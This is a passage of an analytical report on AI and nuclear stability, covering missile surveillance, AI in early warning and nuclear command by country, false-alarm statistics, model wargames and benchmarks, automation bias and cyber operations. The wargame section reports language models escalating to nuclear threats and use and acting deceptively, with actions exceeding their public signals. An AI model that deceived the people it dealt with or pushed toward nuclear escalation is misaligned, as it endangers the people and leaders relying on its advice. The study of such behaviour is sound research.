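Pimpale expects costs to decide the contest. If AI made a leading state's satellites and interceptors ten times cheaper, its rival might have to spend more on each new launcher than the leader spent on finding and defeating it. He supports the tenfold figure with the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI made all of that work free, costs would fall by a factor of about two to three. A tenfold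 cut would also require much cheaper parts and production. Pimpale expects this, but the accounts don't show it. A state hiding its launchers could also use similar AI, if it had access, to design cheaper decoys.

The two camps disagree less about particular countries than their general statements suggest. Lieber and Press expect the most powerful states to keep forces that can survive an attack, and weaker states to struggle to do so. Fetter and Sankaran are confident in countermeasures mainly for "technologically mature and determined adversaries", meaning states like Russia and China. North Korea and Pakistan have smaller forces and less technology, and Bracken wrote in 2020 that they had been slow to see the danger. Russia or China might help North Korea fool American software.

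The prediction that surveillance will soon expose everything is also old. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, the head of the US Air Force, said that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. That period is over, and there is no public evidence that any state can do this to a major power's nuclear forces.

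### What the powers are building, and how their rivals have responded

The United States, China and Russia have all invested heavily in finding moving targets, and they keep their plans secret. Bracken wrote in 2020 that the American effort was aimed mainly at missiles in North Korea, Iran and elsewhere, while China mainly wanted to track ships and aircraft, and Russia wanted to disrupt any NATO move into Poland, the Baltic states or Ukraine. The declared American targets did not include Chinese or Russian missiles.

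Some American projects are public. Project Maven, which began in 2017, used software to pick out targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. In 2018 Reuters reported on research into programs that would search satellite images for signs that North Korea or another adversary was about to launch a nuclear missile. The Space Development Agency, part of the US military, has since begun building large constellations of small satellites. According to Pimpale, the United States also plans a constellation of radar satellites and will launch the first in 2028. Fetter and Sankaran wrote in 2024 that China had launched more than 400 satellites in the previous two years as part of an effort to improve military surveillance and targeting.

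Satellite launches have grown fast, but this is poor evidence of a nuclear arms race. The world put about 100 satellites a year into orbit in the 2000s and more than 2,800 in 2023, mostly for commercial reasons. Armies also want surveillance for conventional war. Lieber and Press argue that arms racing is "nearly inevitable" because the United States will keep improving its sensors and precision weapons whether or not it wants to threaten other countries' nuclear forces. The security dilemma could therefore operate even if no one intended a first strike.

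Evidence that states have responded with more weapons is thin. Bracken suggested in 2020 that an expected doubling of China's arsenal "may reflect" Beijing's understanding of AI-directed search, but he cited no Chinese document or decision. Chinese experts did know about the threat. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li, then at Tsinghua University in Beijing, analysed whether China's DF-31 missiles would survive. He concluded that the huge American arsenal left this in doubt, but he questioned whether a proposed American space radar could track the missiles persistently. The worry about surveillance is therefore older than modern AI, and at least one Chinese expert considered the number of American warheads a greater danger than American sensors.

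The Soviet lorry project suggests that analysts should also look for responses other than new warheads. Concealment may be cheaper, and a state that chose it would have no reason to announce it. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable state could counter persistent surveillance through concealment, but they are unsure whether governments will consider that enough or also want a larger arsenal.

Launch rules could also change. Horowitz (2026) suggests that, at this early stage, nuclear states with less confidence in their second-strike forces appear more likely than more confident ones to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation. Pimpale predicts that states which merely expect to become vulnerable will rely more on launch on warning. President Putin said in 2022 that Russian doctrine already rested on launch on warning, a policy that predates modern AI. No government is publicly known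 to have adopted a faster launch rule because a rival's software might find its missiles, though such a rule would probably be secret.

### Finding secret weapons programmes

Surveillance also affects how many states have nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb secretly and technologies that help others detect it. Language models could replace some of the scarce experts a weapons programme needs, but AI can also search satellite images and trade records for signs of such a programme.

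Their model calculates an index by subtracting the strength of detection from the strength of concealment. They start concealment at 20 and detection at 50, so the index is −30 and detectors have the advantage. Concealment grows quickly and eventually levels off; the early growth is fast because companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. Detection improves in jumps, often after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to stronger inspection rules. If concealment reached 80 before detection passed 70, the index would be +10 or more and a secret programme would have the advantage.

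Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to represent today's balance, and they present the index as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. A state building a bomb still has to produce enriched uranium or plutonium. This has usually required large facilities or released detectable emissions, and advice from a language model doesn't hide the facilities or the emissions.

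## Early warning and nuclear command: what AI does there now

A state that doubts its missiles can stay hidden has more reason to fire them as soon as it detects an attack, so it needs early warning it can trust. Computers have helped provide that warning since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes an American network called SAGE that processed radar data on bombers, missile-warning radars that filtered out clutter automatically, and satellites that by the 1970s could recognise a missile's plume by its infrared signature.

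Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, reports that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all have older, rule-based AI in these systems, and that it has little in common with the models now in wide use. It is therefore true, but not very informative, to say that AI is already part of nuclear command. The important question is whether governments have added machine learning, and the public record on that consists mostly of tests and plans.

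### What is in service, in test and proposed

The United States publishes the most about its nuclear command system. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes US warning systems as semi-automated, with officers interpreting the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi describes neither as operational. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions continuing work on AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications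 from cyberattack.

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a SIPRI survey (Saalman, 2026), lists possible uses of AI in American systems, including radio receivers, terminals for bomber crews and the voice conference in which a president would consult commanders. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

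Many more American examples come from outside nuclear command. The Air Force wants an AI tool to combine maintenance data on the Minuteman III missile from about 60 separate systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. Government laboratories use AI to model the ageing of warheads, and AI has flown an experimental drone in formation with a nuclear-capable F-15E. Saalman groups the laboratories' work and the drone with nuclear command equipment as "nuclear and nuclear-related systems", and her summary of the American entries lists a particle accelerator in California alongside the Air Force's nuclear communications equipment. Counting such examples with those from nuclear command makes AI look far more established in nuclear command than it is. The risks differ too, since a mistake in warning software could contribute to a war, while one in maintenance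 software may ground a bomber.

Satellites that track missiles for missile defence can also provide early warning of a nuclear attack. Space Systems Command, which buys satellites for the US Space Force, has said in the context of missile defence that missile-tracking satellites and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". The Pentagon could therefore bring AI into nuclear warning without separately deciding to do so.

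China publishes much less, and most of Saalman's evidence on the country comes from journals, contracts and press reports. Researchers at the Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic gliders. A state missile company had begun work by 2015 on combining data from several radars. Both projects could improve warning, but neither shows what China has in service. One reported contract, from 2020, was for an AI-based "early warning platform" to detect cyberattacks, not missiles.

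Saalman writes in her summary that China has integrated situational awareness and decision-making functions into its H-6N and H-20 bombers. In the chapter on these systems, she makes the much weaker claim that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion".

Indian officials avoid the subject. Saalman describes a "concerted refusal" by India's envoys to the UN to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with her, and a 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear". Outside nuclear command, an Indian defence laboratory says it uses AI to streamline the production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni. Saalman also lists an AI image processor on India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons. However, one article she cites describes the AI as an upgrade in November 2024, after India had received those aircraft, so it is unclear whether India's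 Rafales have the processor.

For Russia, Britain and France, Saltini drew on reviews of each country's debate and on confidential discussions among experts. She found that all three, like China and the United States, see value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions, and stress human oversight. But official sources gave few details of how these states would use advanced AI in their nuclear forces. Her study is three years old and is better evidence of the states' attitudes than of the equipment they have.

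Russia, Britain and France have different reasons to want better warning. President Putin has said that Russian doctrine rests on launch on warning, so Russia has much to gain from faster, more reliable warning. All of Britain's nuclear weapons and most of France's are on submarines, so both countries can wait for an attack to land before they respond. Britain also relies on American missile-warning data, so new American software could affect what a British prime minister hears in a crisis.

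| Country | In service in NC3 | In development or test | Proposed or under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rule-based processing of radar and satellite data | Software to reject false missile tracks; AI for cyber defence | Software to merge warning and intelligence data; AI in communications equipment |
| China | Rule-based software | Research on tracking gliders and combining radar data | Chinese scholars suggest AI to make warning more reliable |
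| India | No official information | No official information | Retired officers and academics discuss it |
| Russia, Britain and France | Rule-based software | Few official details | Interest in AI for threat detection and decision support |

Neither Saalman nor Saltini covers Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

### Is nuclear AI taking a back seat or racing ahead?

Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. But three months later, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing to integrate AI tools" into their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems.

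Scharre and Depp rely on their own judgement of the Pentagon's priorities. They point to its use of AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran, but cite no budget or policy document. Kimball refers to the Pentagon's wish for a "decision advantage", but names no AI system that any of the three countries has added to nuclear command. The phrase also appears in the title of a 2023 Pentagon AI strategy, but Hays notes that the strategy's uses of AI are not specific to NC3.

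Both claims could be partly true. Kimball's covers both conventional forces, where the evidence of rapid adoption is strong, and nuclear command, where it is weak. Scharre and Depp discuss one country's priorities, and a low-priority project can still grow quickly. But the record on American nuclear command fits Scharre and Depp's account better. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told senators about opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". He is unlikely to have described it that way if the work were well advanced.

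This may be changing. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Cotton's successor, Admiral Correll, has listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the tasks of nuclear modernisation. The Defense Innovation Unit's plan to merge warning data also became public after Scharre and Depp wrote. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering systems meant to predict a nuclear launch. The military calls stopping a missile before launch "left of launch", and the methods include sabotage, cyberattack and air strikes. A mistaken prediction could lead to an attack on nuclear forces that were not about to fire.

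Nobody outside the Chinese and Russian governments can settle the question for those two countries.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and relations between the superpowers were very bad. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

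Petrov reasoned that the United States, which had about a thousand land-based missiles, would hardly start a nuclear war by launching only five. He also distrusted the satellites, which had entered service only the year before. Ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence because missiles from America would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. Petrov later said that when he made the decision, he put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

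Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radars, so we can't know whether he prevented a war. But his best reason to doubt the warning came from outside the satellite data. The reported attack didn't match his idea of how a real American one would begin.

Better software might well have caught the error. Hays writes that the American military is exploring AI to tell real threats from solar reflections and space debris, and a program trained on enough reflections could learn to recognise them.

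The American false alarm of 1979 began when a training exercise that simulated a Soviet attack entered the live warning computers. The 1980 false alarms came from a faulty chip that generated false counts of incoming missiles. Software better at recognising missiles would not have helped in either case, because the sensors had not detected any. Agahi suggests that AI could also look for unusual readings that point to broken equipment. Such a check might have caught the faulty chip.

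### What fewer false alarms would change

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system almost never misses a real attack, but it raises a false alarm once every 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Over a million days, there would be on average one real attack and 100 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

If p is the daily chance of an attack and f is the daily chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is approximately p/(p + f). Suppose p is one in a million and f is one in 10,000, so about 1% of alarms are real. Software that cut false alarms a hundredfold would raise that share to about 50%. This would be a large improvement, but about half of the alarms that reached a president would still be false.

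| Daily chance of attack | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One every 10,000 days | 1 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One every 1,000,000 days | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | One every 10,000 days | 91 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | One every 1,000,000 days | 99.9 per cent |

The last two rows could describe a severe crisis. The sensors and software are the same as in the first two rows, but an alarm is much more likely to be real because an attack is more likely. Nobody can measure the daily chance of an attack, so leaders have to estimate it from politics and intelligence. If they overestimate it, they may believe a false alarm that they would have dismissed at a calmer time.

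Stricter software may also reject real attacks. If it missed one attack in ten, the 50 per cent in the second row would fall only to 47 per cent, so an alarm would be almost as informative as before. But leaders could no longer rely as much on the absence of an alarm, and a state that feared missing an attack might keep its forces on higher alert.

The United States already gets similar protection by checking whether infrared satellites and radar agree. If the radar wrongly confirmed one false satellite alarm in 100, and its errors were independent of the satellites', the two together would produce one false alarm every million days, the same as with the hundredfold improvement. A program that merged both streams of data could weaken this protection, because one flaw might affect how it processes both. Hays warns that automation could speed up the process so much that it bypasses the sensors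 needed to confirm a first report.

AI could also give leaders more time. If the president has eight minutes to decide and software saves two minutes of assessment, the president has ten minutes, a quarter more, to think or to wait for the radar. The gain disappears if commanders use the two minutes to launch sooner. For this reason, Hays recommends that the United States put resilience ahead of speed when it modernises NC3.

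### Where the training data run out

Satellites have recorded decades of missile tests, space launches and conventional wars, so a program can compare the heat of a new launch with that of many earlier ones. No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so no recordings of one exist. Engineers can simulate attacks, but only with the missiles, decoys and tactics they have thought of. The Air Force's experimental targeting program, which was far less accurate than its own estimates, failed because of a change in conditions much smaller than a shift from peace to nuclear war.

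Rare false alarms present a similar problem. To be 95 per cent confident that a system raises no more than one false alarm per million days, engineers would need about 3 million days, or 8,200 years, without a false alarm. American satellites have been watching for launches since the 1970s, which gives at most about 20,000 days of recordings, so even a real hundredfold improvement might be impossible to prove from experience. Engineers can replay those recordings through new software and add simulated faults, but they can't be sure the tests include the next unexpected cause of a false alarm, like the clouds in Petrov's case.

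There is even less evidence from which to learn intent. Agahi points out that software may be good at detecting a launch, but deciding whether it is a threat requires understanding the political and military situation. A warning of five missiles could mean an attack, a test, an accident or a sensor fault. Language models are trained on public text that covers politics, but Saalman notes that it contains more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. The models have become much more capable since the studies she cites, but they still have few real nuclear crises to learn from. Officers may also trust a confident answer more than they should.

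### Does the evidence point to a race in nuclear command?

The evidence partly meets the rivalry test. Saalman found that Chinese researchers follow American military AI closely, and she describes China as an "integral factor" in American initiatives on AI and nuclear weapons. But the usual reasons for modernising warning systems are ageing equipment and more data than analysts can handle, and both would exist without a rival. Saltini warned in 2023 that fear of falling behind might push states to put unreliable AI into NC3, but she had not observed this happening.

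There isn't enough evidence to pass the tests of pace or response. No public figures show how many AI systems each country has added to nuclear command or what they cost, and the known American projects are mostly at an early stage. There is also no documented case of a government adding AI to its warning system because a rival had done so.

The use of AI in NC3 does not by itself pass the nuclear link test. No government is publicly known to have changed its warhead numbers, alert levels or launch rules because of AI in a warning system. But two studies that Saalman cites show that analysts in China and the United States have connected AI with the kinds of missile their countries might need.

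The Chinese study, published by Tsinghua University in 2018, found that AI-aided reconnaissance had increased Chinese and Russian fears for their mobile missiles. It gave stronger silos as an example of how a state could preserve its ability to retaliate after a first strike. Because this idea was already circulating in Beijing, it is somewhat more plausible that AI influenced the decision to build the new silo fields that researchers found in China in 2021. But academics wrote the study, and it discussed strengthening silos, not building hundreds more.

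The American study, published in 2024 by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argued that AI and better sensors could make missile submarines easier to find. It suggested exploring truck-mounted missiles as a supplement. The United States has not adopted the idea for its next land-based missile, Sentinel, which will go into silos.

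## AI advice in a nuclear crisis: what experiments show

Early-warning systems can detect a possible missile attack, but leaders still have to decide how to respond. Armed forces increasingly want AI to help with that decision too. They expect the side that understands a situation and acts on it first to win, an edge the Pentagon calls "decision advantage".

### What faster decisions are worth

The best evidence that AI speeds up military decisions comes from conventional targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that finds and ranks targets. With it, 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting unit of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Companies also use speed to sell AI to armed forces.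 *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) quotes a 2024 announcement by OpenAI and the defence firm Anduril that promised "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations".

Speed matters less in nuclear retaliation than in conventional battle. An army that strikes a convoy ten minutes sooner may catch it before it moves. A president whose nuclear forces would survive a first strike can retaliate an hour later to much the same effect, and so has more to gain from taking time to get the decision right. Speed becomes valuable when leaders fear losing their silos or command system, or when they want to destroy an enemy's mobile launchers before they disperse. Deciding faster therefore matters most for launch on warning and counterforce, the two most dangerous ways to use nuclear weapons.

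### Simulated crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal of intent and a private action, which could differ from the signal. They moved simultaneously. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them, which included 125 for nuclear signalling such as alerts, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat of strategic strikes and 1,000 for all-out strategic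 war. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and the other 12 had a deadline.

At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95 per cent of the games, and 850 or higher in 76 per cent. The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached each level.

| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | 0 |
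| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

Payne's figure of 95 per cent for tactical nuclear use may be too high, because it counts every action numbered 450 or higher, and some of those were threats. In one game, Claude's stated reason for threatening strategic strikes was to apply pressure "while staying below actual nuclear use". A model that went straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would count as having used nuclear weapons without firing any.

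The figures for all-out war should also be read with caution. Models reached it three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in another, and random accidents in the simulation raised both to all-out war (1,000). Payne had included these accidents to represent miscommunication or technical failure, and each replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the accidents could only escalate and began only once a game had reached nuclear levels. They occurred in 86 per cent of the games, so they may also have affected many later choices.

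Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2 the most. It reached 450 in only one of its six open-ended appearances, but in all eight with a deadline. The median of its highest actions rose from 175 to 900. This pattern is unlikely to be luck, because nine crossings spread at random among the 14 appearances would include all eight with a deadline only about 0.3 per cent of the time. But Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a fear of a first strike or a threat to a regime's survival, and those situations might have provoked escalation even without a time limit.

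Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at nuclear levels. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took, a return to the starting line, made up about 7 per cent of their choices. But when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

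The set-up encouraged some of the aggression. Payne gave one of the two leaders an unpredictable, risk-tolerant character, and in one scenario a rising power was told that "this opportunity may not come again". The games also had winners and losers, and nothing real was at stake. A model that escalates under these conditions may just be following the role it was given. The games are therefore better evidence of what models can do when asked to win than of what they would recommend to a president who wanted to avoid a war.

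### Asking for advice instead

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight American and Chinese models for recommendations in 151 multiple-choice scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country asking and some of the wording, and gave each model every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

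In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

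These rates look very different from Payne's, partly because he counted whole games. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The remaining difference probably comes from Payne's rules, which gave each model an enemy and a contest to win. The studies also used different models, although both included GPT-5.2.

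Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of framing by adding statements that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The researchers did not test deadlines, so their results neither support nor contradict Payne's finding about deadlines.

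The country being advised affected the answers more than the framing did. Across all the models, 31 per cent of answers were nuclear when the advice was for North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it was for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Language may also matter. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

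The answers were also inconsistent, which is a more basic problem for anyone who wants advice. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time, the chance that it will do so at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

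### How the newer models differ from those of 2024

Two studies from 2024 started this line of research. Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between invented countries and found that most AI models escalated, in sudden and unpredictable jumps. A few of these games ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they changed with details of the scenario.

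Payne's models behaved less randomly. They kept track of an opponent's record and used deception in a consistent way. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but exceeded them 70 per cent of the time at middle levels of escalation. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, partly because it held back while they advanced. The design may explain some of this, since Payne gave the models a memory of past turns and required them to make predictions. He didn't run the 2024 models through the same games. The benchmark also shows that models are still sensitive to wording and vary between repeated runs.

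Companies have released stronger models than the ones in either 2026 study, and a military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools. There is no public evidence that any government uses a language model to advise on launching nuclear weapons. The experiments are a reason to test such a system before adopting it, but they can't show how it would perform.

### Whether people follow the machine

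The effect of AI advice depends on who receives it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice even when it is reliable.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and said it came from either an AI system or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answer.

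When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to it and civilians 18.2 per cent, according to the study's statistical model. The study's headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower because they are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the AI was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases.

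Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it, because the researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Identifying aircraft from pictures is also much simpler than judging whether a country is about to attack.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, and conclude that people distrust machines more often than they over-trust them. The 45 per cent figure is probably far too high. Each civilian had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of receiving AI advice in each, so civilians should have received advice in about 1,560 easier rounds in total. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592, so they seem to have included nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which people already agreed with correct advice and had nothing to change.

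Distrusting an automated system can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. But a system's good record can make over-trust worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Officers might therefore be least prepared for an error by a warning system that had worked well for 20 years.

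A false report during the war with Iran shows how an AI error can spread outside the laboratory. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, revealed that American forces had received a report of a Chinese ship carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship, and it had misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format made them look reliable. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the intelligence and stopped the operation.

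CNN's account relies on four people familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. If the account is right, people caught the error only just before two nuclear powers confronted each other directly. The chatbot was not part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that a review of nuclear risks should also cover conventional platforms, sensors and intelligence, because AI there could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

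### Too much information

Accurate AI could also do harm. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can give leaders more information than they can absorb in a crisis and so worsen existing weaknesses in human judgement. One such weakness is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

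Slovic and Lin cite an experiment in which researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults to imagine a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Among those told it would kill 2 million, support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent.

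The participants had accurate casualty figures, so better information alone would not have solved the problem. But the experiment did not use AI or overload participants with messages, so the claim about overload is an inference. Slovic and Lin illustrate the claim with an AI system that correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. A worried official might think the other side is preparing to attack when it is only dispersing its launchers to protect them.

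More reports of this kind could leave less time to think about each one. If staff have eight minutes and need one minute to check a report, they can check eight. If software sends 40, they must ignore the other 32 or accept them unchecked. Software that passed on only the eight most important reports would avoid this, but it would also determine what leaders didn't see.

Surveys of Americans may also be a poor guide to how foreign leaders would behave. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that authoritarian rulers are freer to act on biases such as overconfidence, because institutions and public opinion constrain them less.

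### How AI could slow a crisis

AI could also help leaders avoid a hasty decision. It could save time in assessing a warning and check claims that people would otherwise accept. In the Chinese ship case, a separate program that compared the report with its sources might have caught the error before any aircraft took off.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives another example from the same war. A missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school. American investigators found that the military had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that its computer systems did not exchange data. A program that searched all the relevant records might have found the note. But the military was already using AI to select targets, and faster targeting leaves people less time to notice missing information.

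AI could also suggest options that hurried officials would overlook. Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions and reran them. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects. Many of the alternatives they proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 included a nuclear element.

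But offering more options can also reduce restraint. In a later part of the experiment that Slovic and Lin describe, participants saw both nuclear strikes side by side. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but the total share choosing a nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller one looked moderate by comparison. An AI system that quickly drew up several nuclear plans could have the same effect, even if it recommended none of them.

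A better test would put experienced officials through the same simulated crisis, some with AI advice and some without. Researchers could then compare how long the two groups took, which options they considered and what they chose. Payne's games had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues list the study of people working with models as future research.

### How one side's speed shortens the other's time

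Competition to decide faster could be dangerous even if the advice is good. A state's time to respond runs from when it notices an opponent's preparations until the attack lands. Suppose an attacker needs six hours to prepare a missile strike and the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive. A defender that notices the preparations at once has six and a half hours to disperse its launchers, contact the attacker or decide how to respond. If AI cuts the preparation to ten minutes, the defender has only 40 minutes. Better planning software can't reduce the defender's time below 30 minutes, because it doesn't shorten the missiles' flight.

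The defender might buy similar software, adopt launch on warning or let local commanders act without waiting for the capital. Any of these steps could leave the original attacker with less time in the next crisis, giving it a reason to speed up again. Scharre's "arms race in speed" could reach nuclear forces this way. A defender that trusts its second-strike force has less reason to take these steps.

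There is good evidence that armed forces are trying to become faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force, using AI in everything from campaign planning to strikes. Kahn and colleagues write that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures, which shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it. SIPRI (2026) reports that Chinese experts are pursuing capabilities similar to America's, while warning that AI could intensify escalation and arms races.

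This is evidence of rivalry, and China's interest in similar capabilities is a weak sign that it is responding to its rivals. But three countries could adopt the same technology at the same time just because it has become available. There is no public case of one of them shortening its procedures after learning that a rival had become faster, which is the evidence needed to show a response.

The evidence for a nuclear link is even weaker. The clearest demonstration of faster targeting comes from a war against Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. No government is publicly known to have changed its launch rules or alert levels because a rival's AI left it less time to decide. An American president might have only a few minutes to decide on retaliation because of the short flight time of ballistic missiles, and governments were planning around that limit decades before language models existed.

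## Cyber operations: AI, secret access and nuclear command

In a cyber operation, a state uses software to watch, alter or disable somebody else's computers. A leader with only minutes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons relies on computers that a rival may have entered months earlier. The nuclear powers also compete in cyber operations, but outsiders can't count cyber weapons as they can silos and submarines.

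### Why nobody can count cyber weapons

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider take control of the computer. Specialists call such a flaw a "zero-day" if an attacker finds it before the software's maker does, because the maker has had no time to fix it.

A state can't show its zero-days to an inspector, because a zero-day loses most of its value once the other side learns of it and repairs the software. A missile is still useful after the enemy has seen it, and its owner may want it to be seen as a deterrent. New START worked partly because both sides declared their forces, and it is hard to imagine a similar treaty for cyber weapons.

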